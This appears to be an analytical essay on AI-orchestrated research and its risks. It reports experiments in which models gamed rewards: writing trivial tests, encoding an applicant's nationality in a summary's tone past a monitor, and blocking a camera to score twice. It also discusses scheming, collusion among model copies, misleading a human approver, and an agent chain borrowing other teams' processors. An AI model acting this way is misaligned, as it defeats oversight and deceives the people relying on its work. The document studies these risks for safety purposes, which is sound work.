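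| How the project adopted AI review | Share of projects | Days per thousand lines before AI | Change once agents reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 8.5 | 2.5 fewer |
| Quickly, starting with models that only comment | 22% | 5.4 | No significant change |
| Quickly, starting with agents | 32% | 10.4 | 4.5 fewer |

In the two groups that sped up, reviews were fastest when an agent started them or several agents took part. Typically, an agent summarised the change and a person replied with one short comment. In one example the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project merged the change. But when a commenting model joined a discussion that a person had started, people wrote a median of four comments instead of two, and the review took longer than one by people alone.

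Zhong and colleagues conclude that the faster reviews were not better, but they looked for six warning signs, such as very large changes, missing descriptions and long delays, rather than counting missed bugs. After AI reviewers arrived, 69% to 76% of reviews by people alone showed at least one of these signs, and most kinds of review involving AI showed them more often. The difference came mainly from one sign, a single reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. A project that runs the same AI on every change will almost always show this sign. Relying on one reviewer can narrow the range of problems that anyone notices, but the result is much weaker evidence of worse software than a count of defects would be.

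*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that related code changes follow review comments more often when people review code written by people than when AI agents take part. The agents' comments may be less useful, or developers may take a colleague's comments more seriously. Either way, counting AI comments would overstate how much checking the agents do.

A good summary can shorten a person's review without making it worse. On Boonstra's team, every pull request comes with an AI-written guide to what changes, what might break and how risky it is, so that reviewers can concentrate on the important parts. Reviewers in distant time zones approve changes on condition that the tests pass, which avoids 12-hour delays. This is safe if software enforces the condition, which it did not at the start-up where two conditional approvals went through as ordinary ones. Boonstra also describes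 approval fatigue, in which people who face a constant stream of small requests start approving them by reflex. Short tasks produce such a stream. If an orchestrator asks the integrator to confirm fifty small results, she may spend an hour and catch fewer mistakes than if she had examined three properly.

### Mistakes that every check accepts

Most of these checks compare a result with its specification, so they can't reveal that the specification is wrong. Suppose a researcher asks an orchestrator to find the training change that makes a model give the fewest false answers. The orchestrator writes a task for each change, tests check the scripts, and AI reviewers confirm that each script does what its task requires. The winning change could be one that makes the model decline every question, and so give no false answers. Every check would still pass, because nobody specified that the model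 should remain useful.

The researcher would notice this quickly if she looked at the final results. A subtler mistake could survive, such as the orchestrator telling its agents to count a partly correct reply as correct. Every task would follow that rule, so the results would agree with each other and look more reliable than they are. A person who writes fifty instructions herself has more chances to make a mistake, but also more chances to notice one, whereas a mistake in a plan she approves reaches all fifty tasks. Her time is therefore probably best spent checking the plan and tracing a few results back to the raw data.

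More AI reviewers help only if they don't all miss the same mistakes. Say an AI makes a mistake in 10% of tasks and a reviewer catches 80% of mistakes. If author and reviewers err independently, mistakes remain in 2% of tasks after one review and 0.4% after two. Now suppose half of the mistakes come from misreading the request in a way that the reviewers share. Mistakes then remain in 6% of tasks after one review and 5.2% after two, and further reviews can't get the figure below 5%.

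Voting can also reduce accuracy. By MAKER's formula, if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of accepting the right answer to 23%. The method works only when no wrong answer is more likely than the right one.

Even MAKER's very uniform steps had some shared errors. If mistakes had been independent, Meyerson and colleagues would have expected the first two votes to both be wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. Both were wrong much more often when they accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers removed some of the shared errors, but one step still needed 18 rounds of voting. For harder cases, they suggest rewording the request between votes or using different models.

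*TasteVal* relies on a model to check others for cheating, such as training on data that the rules reserved for testing. The auditor, a version of Claude Opus 5.5, flagged none of the final submissions from the strongest models, which included Opus 5.5 itself. Programs enforced some of the rules, and Jaffe and Sherburn confirmed every submission the auditor flagged, but that confirmation could only remove false alarms. If Opus 5.5 had broken a rule in a way that it doesn't recognise as cheating, the auditor could have missed it for the same reason. Checking a random sample of the unflagged submissions by hand would give an estimate of how often that happens.

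Sampling is useful for an integrator too. She could also plant known mistakes in some tasks and count how many her AI reviewers find, or ask a model from another company to write a second specification from her original request. Where the two specifications differ, her request was probably unclear. None of this takes much of her time, but comparing specifications can miss a problem if both models misread the request in the same way.

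The checkers of the Riemann proof came much closer to being independent. Different people wrote them in different programming languages, and they all had to follow an exact definition of a valid proof, which AI reviewers of a research plan don't have.

### Letting AI choose the next step

The integrator also decides what to do next, and Anthropic tested whether AI could make that decision better than its own researchers. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, Anthropic identified a moment when the researcher took an unhelpful direction before later returning to a useful one. It gave various models only the work up to that moment and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's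 step or the researcher's was better.

There were 129 such moments. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher in 51% of them, and Mythos Preview did so in 64% in April 2026. With so few cases, each figure could be off by about eight percentage points by chance. Nobody carried out the proposed steps, so the judge had to guess where they would have led.

The selection of moments matters even more, as Anthropic points out, because they all came from cases in which the researcher had chosen badly, so an alternative had a good chance of looking better. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. With win rates of 64% on weak choices and 20% on strong ones, Mythos Preview would beat a researcher in at least half of all decisions only if more than two thirds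 of the researcher's choices were weak. The second test also shows that the judge didn't simply favour other Claude models, though it can't rule out a smaller bias.

A model like that could still be useful for second opinions. The researcher would have to recognise when its suggestion was better than her own plan, and she would spend time reading suggestions even when her plan was right. But avoiding one bad experiment could save her a day, so spending a few minutes on each decision might well be worthwhile.

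*TasteVal* is stronger evidence because its models' experiments were actually run. It has eight research problems, including choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each run had 40 hours on one advanced processor, with experiments done one at a time. The 24 human experts had the same Coder and limits, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. For each problem, Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much processor time the model and the best expert attempt needed to reach the same score.

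Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much. It was 2.3 times as efficient (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37), and its average run cost about a thirtieth of an expert's. In the false-answers project, a gain like that would mean fewer overnight training runs. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only about every 15 months, so the recent models have mainly become quicker at reaching good results.

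The problems gave quick feedback and had a score that showed which attempt was better. Anthropic's agents had the same advantage in an April 2026 project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine agents worked in parallel and shared their findings in a common forum. They designed every experiment themselves. The score measured how much they closed the gap in performance between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, so people still had to find out where the method worked.

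AI seems to be weaker at deciding which problems are worth working on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with those preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. *TASTE* estimates that other researchers would agree on 77%.

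A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had discussed and revised their judgements, while the models had no chance to do so. According to the reply, this was true, and the researchers' agreement before the discussion was 53%, no better than chance. The 77% also comes only from pairs on which researchers felt confident and gave clearly different scores. So the gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks. Because the benchmark treats the researchers' preferences as correct, a model with better judgement would lose points when it disagreed with them. Finding out who is right would require carrying out both the rejected and the preferred proposals, which could take months.

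For now, AI can do much of the work of choosing experiments once someone has set a problem and a way to score the results. Even if this halved the wholly human part of the two-hour example, choosing the problem and deciding what counts as success would take about half of the remaining time.

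## Whether a system built from short tasks is still limited to short tasks

An orchestrator could raise the maximum speedup for half-hour tasks from 1.8 to 7.7, because it takes over most of the specifying, checking and joining. But someone who kept tasks short to make scheming less likely may lose that protection by using one. Each model call still does only half an hour's work, but together the calls carry out a much longer project without a person steering it from one task to the next.

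### Speed or safety

The worry rests on four premises:

1. Short tasks guard against scheming only if no AI in the system pursues aims that span the whole project.
2. When a person joins the tasks, no AI needs such aims.
3. A person who joins the tasks limits how fast the project can go.
4. An AI that joins the tasks removes most of that limit, but may itself come to pursue aims that span the project.

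If all four hold, people have to choose between speed and safety.

The first is true almost by definition, since a schemer has goals that reach beyond its current episode. But scheming isn't the only danger. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026) argues that agents automating alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if they had no hidden goals. It attributes this risk to the many fuzzy tasks in the research that are hard to supervise.

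Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) supports the second premise. A research field can aim at a distant result, such as a future with safe AI, while each contributing AI works only towards something much nearer. But an AI that doesn't need long-range aims may still have acquired them in training.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, disputes the third premise. He distinguishes three roles for people in automated research. Participants act inside the process and can delay it, guides set its objectives and assess its results, and monitors watch for danger and intervene when necessary. Guides and monitors can work while the research continues, so they don't have to slow it down. Carlsmith similarly imagines people who evaluate automated research as it appears and step in only if they find a problem. An integrator, however, is a participant, because the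 next task can't start until she has specified it. Drexler and Carlsmith describe how to avoid joining tasks by hand, so their arguments don't refute the third premise for anyone who still joins them that way.

The fourth premise is the weakest. An orchestrator has to plan across the whole project, but its goals don't have to include the project's outcome. The AI in Carlsmith's billion-dollar example plans a year ahead, but its only goal is the reward for its latest suggestion. He compares it to a series of separate agents, each with goals that cover only a very short time. Whether an orchestrator has such short-term goals depends largely on how its developers train it.

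### Four ways to run the same project

Suppose the researcher extends the false-answers project to 50 half-hour tasks, which would take her 25 hours by hand. For simplicity, assume that the AI never fails and works instantly.

She could write every specification herself. At 16.5 minutes of handling per task, the project would take 13.75 hours of her time. The plan would be in her head and her notes, and each model call would contain only its own task.

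She could also have an AI draft the specifications and edit them herself. If editing takes one minute where writing took five, she saves 200 minutes and spends about 10.4 hours. She still decides on every step. The drafts may influence her more than she realises, but she has 50 chances to notice that the project is drifting.

A third option is a fixed program that passes results from one short call to the next. Suppose she spends four hours writing and testing the program and 2.75 hours checking samples of the work and the final report, for a total of 6.75 hours. A second project of the same kind would need only the 2.75 hours of checking. The plan is in the program, where anyone can read it. But she changed course when she noticed the declined answers, and a fixed program can't do that unless one of its calls decides what to do next. With such a call, part of the plan moves into the notes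 that the program passes along.

Finally, she could hand the project to an orchestrator trained on the outcomes of whole projects. She would spend half an hour approving its plan and the same 2.75 hours checking, for a total of 3.25 hours, which matches the earlier guess for successful delegation.

| Arrangement | Where the long-range plan is | Who can read it | What training rewards | Human time | Ceiling |
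|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person writes every specification | Her head and her notes | She can, and anyone she shows | The result of each short task | 13.75 hours | 1.8 |
| Person edits AI drafts | Her head and the drafts | She reads every draft before anything happens | Each task's result and her approval of each draft | 10.4 hours | 2.4 |
| Fixed program joins short calls | The program and its notes | Anyone with access to them | Each call's output, judged on its own | 6.75 hours | 3.7 |
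| Orchestrator trained on outcomes | Partly in text, partly inside the model | People can read only what it writes down | The final result of the whole project | 3.25 hours | 7.7 |

The last arrangement is the fastest because an AI joins the tasks during the project. It is probably also the riskiest, and much of the added risk comes from what its developers rewarded during training. They could instead train an orchestrator only on whether a reviewer approves each plan and each next task. The researcher would save as much time, since she would still spend half an hour reading the plan. But she might get worse plans, and somebody would have to supply all those approvals during training.

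### The case for many small parts

Drexler proposes a growing collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, as an alternative to one powerful agent. One service would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do everything a general agent could. To design a machine, for example, one service would turn a client's wishes into technical requirements, while others would propose designs, simulate them and score them. No service would have the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. Developers would also select services for doing their own tasks efficiently, so anything else a service did would count against it.

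Ought, a research organisation, made a related case for training. It calls a system *process-based* if people understand how it divides a task and supervise the steps, and *outcome-based* if developers optimise the whole system for its final results. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the James Webb Space Telescope as an example of trust in a process. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding them, without having seen earlier copies succeed. Similarly, an AI can review whether iron supplements help someone by finding the studies, discarding those with weak methods and combining the rest. A person can check each step without waiting to see whether the supplements helped. Ought adds that dividing up a task is itself a task, so the system can do that too.

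A chain of short calls therefore has two possible advantages over one long-running agent. The model behind each call has trained only on short tasks, so it may be less likely to develop long-term goals. Each call also passes the plan to the next as readable text, which a person or another program can inspect.

Both advantages depend on how people build the chain. Drexler expected specialised parts and saw no compelling reason to train one system on radically different tasks. General-purpose language models have since provided such a reason, and a company can now fill every role with copies of the same model. If that model has learned from long projects, every part of the chain has too. Drexler also thought that AI systems would collude to deceive people only under peculiar and fragile conditions. Copies of one model would share any hidden goal, which makes at least one of those conditions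 easier to meet.

### Testing approval in place of outcomes

*MONA*, by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, contains the most direct evidence on what training should reward. Where ordinary reinforcement learning counts every later reward towards an action, MONA replaces the later ones with an overseer's approval. For the first of T actions, the two methods therefore maximise different sums:

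ordinary training = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

MONA = r₁ + approval of the first action

The researchers compared the methods in three settings, with the same rewards for both.

In the first, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they covered very little. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so simple that bad code could pass. With MONA, the model earned less training reward, but its code did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.

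The second setting is closer to a chain of short tasks, because the model had to write a handoff note. It summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality and found almost none, but the model with ordinary training still learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the model praised a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an otherwise identical English applicant, it warned of very little disposable income. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, this model's decisions got much worse, while the MONA model's did not.

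A person could have read every word of those summaries and found nothing wrong. Readable notes are therefore a weak safeguard if training rewards the writer and the reader of a note for their joint result. The model hid nationality in the tone even in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it, so the penalty was not the cause. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

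The third setting was a small grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera could push in a second box and score twice. In a version with a neural network, the agent cheated this way 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after training with MONA.

The method stops working if approval depends on what happens next. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary, and used the resulting score as the approval. The hidden signal came back because the frozen copy also responded to tone. A company could easily recreate this problem by rewarding each note for how well the next call does with it, which would seem a sensible way to get better notes. Asking outside forecasters to judge the notes might not help either, because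 they could spot the signal, correctly predict a high score and approve the note for that reason.

These experiments show how the mechanism works, but they provide little evidence about a chain of 50 tasks. The two with language models had only two steps each and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now old. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested imperfect approval in the grid setting by replacing the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. In the best run with a learned overseer, the agent didn't cheat, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, while the original experiment used about a million. An agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn to cheat at it, so this result doesn't show that imperfect approval is safe.

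### What approval costs

Training on approval also limits what a model can learn. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. *MONA* says that its method would probably never produce such a move, because no overseer would have seen its value in advance. An orchestrator trained on approval might likewise miss an important experiment that looks pointless beforehand. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also predicts that short-sighted training will reduce performance. None of these experiments measures the loss on research projects.

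Developers could compromise by training on rewards from the next few steps and on the overseer's approval for everything after that. In the grid setting, counting rewards from more steps made cheating more likely. But when the overseer's judgement was poor, the agent did the task well only if training counted those extra steps. Developers would therefore be most tempted to count more steps on tasks where people are worst at judging plans.

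MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming setting, for example, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest piece of work that an overseer can evaluate accurately. By that standard, a step need not be limited to half an hour of work. Several hours of work on well-tested code could count as one step, while a one-page research plan might be too much.

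### How long-range aims could come back

Even if no call has a goal beyond its own reply, the chain can behave as though it had one. Suppose every note includes the goal of cutting false answers by 30% before Friday. If the computing budget runs out, one call might propose borrowing another team's processors, and the next might do so because the note lists it as the plan. Drexler acknowledges that connected services could develop this kind of unintended, agent-like behaviour, and asks for more research on avoiding it. Such a chain could do real damage, but it is easier to correct than a schemer because its goal is written in the notes, where people can find and change it.

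Carlsmith also discusses a warning from the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that a single command could make a powerful planner dangerous, for example one that runs a loop carrying out whatever the planner suggests. Carlsmith shares the worry, but replies that a tool people could misuse is a different problem from an AI that already has dangerous goals of its own. An organisation that uses a fixed program therefore needs to control who can change it.

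Training the whole chain on its results is probably the most likely way for long-range pressure to return. In Ought's account, developers start with parts that each have a clear job, then adjust every part to improve the overall result, and soon nobody can interpret the parts separately. The game-playing system MuZero has a network that looks like a model of the world, but its developers trained all its networks together for reward, so that network need not represent anything a person would recognise. Ought concedes that end-to-end training can almost always improve any single measure of performance, and that it replaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. An attempt to fix a safety problem can also introduce the pressure. If calls learn to write notes that merely impress reviewers, the obvious remedy is to reward notes for how the project turned out.

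Rewarding only approval doesn't entirely remove the risk either. Carlsmith thinks a model is also more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode if developers use short training episodes to teach it to optimise for the distant future. A company that trains a model to refuse to help build a bomb, for example, wants it to refuse even if the bomb would go off in ten years. An orchestrator that earns approval for far-sighted plans might similarly learn to care about the future it plans for. *MONA* claims only that its method removes the incentive for multi-step cheating, and acknowledges that a model might still cheat because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training. The fourth premise could therefore still hold for an orchestrator trained on approval, though this is less likely than for one trained on outcomes.

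### When the approver is in a hurry

If an AI joins the short tasks together, much depends on the half hour in which the researcher approves the plan. Drexler suggests that a decision maker under time pressure could scan a menu of excellent options and choose quickly by instinct. That works if the options are excellent and the AI hasn't learned to make bad ones appealing.

He recognises the second danger and proposes rewarding advice for the results it would have if followed. Suppose a plan is worth 10 points if a researcher carries it out. If the AI's reward depends on what actually happens, a misleading description that raises her chance of approving the plan from 50% to 90% raises the expected reward from 5 to 9. If the reward is calculated as though she had approved, it is 10 whether or not she is misled, so the AI gains nothing by misleading her. But this reward still depends on outcomes,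 so a plan that cheats on the measure of success would score well. MONA has the opposite weakness, because the AI can still gain by making the overseer overrate a plan.

According to Carlsmith, an AI that wants only approval and can fool the person giving it is likely to produce plans that look good but don't work, rather than plans for seizing power. Such plans would waste some time in the false-answers project. But in research that a company relies on to decide whether a model is safe to release, they could lead to the misleading assessments that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

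How much quick approval helps also depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about work that experiments or formal proofs can test, because a bad plan tends to show up in the results. He is more worried about conceptual work, such as arguments about the goals that future AIs might develop, where people can only think and argue, and experts often continue to disagree. On a conceptual project, the researcher might need five hours to understand a plan well enough to approve it. She would then spend 7.75 hours on the whole project instead of 3.25, and the ceiling on her speedup would fall from 7.7 to 3.2, which is still well above the 1.8 she gets by writing every specification herself.
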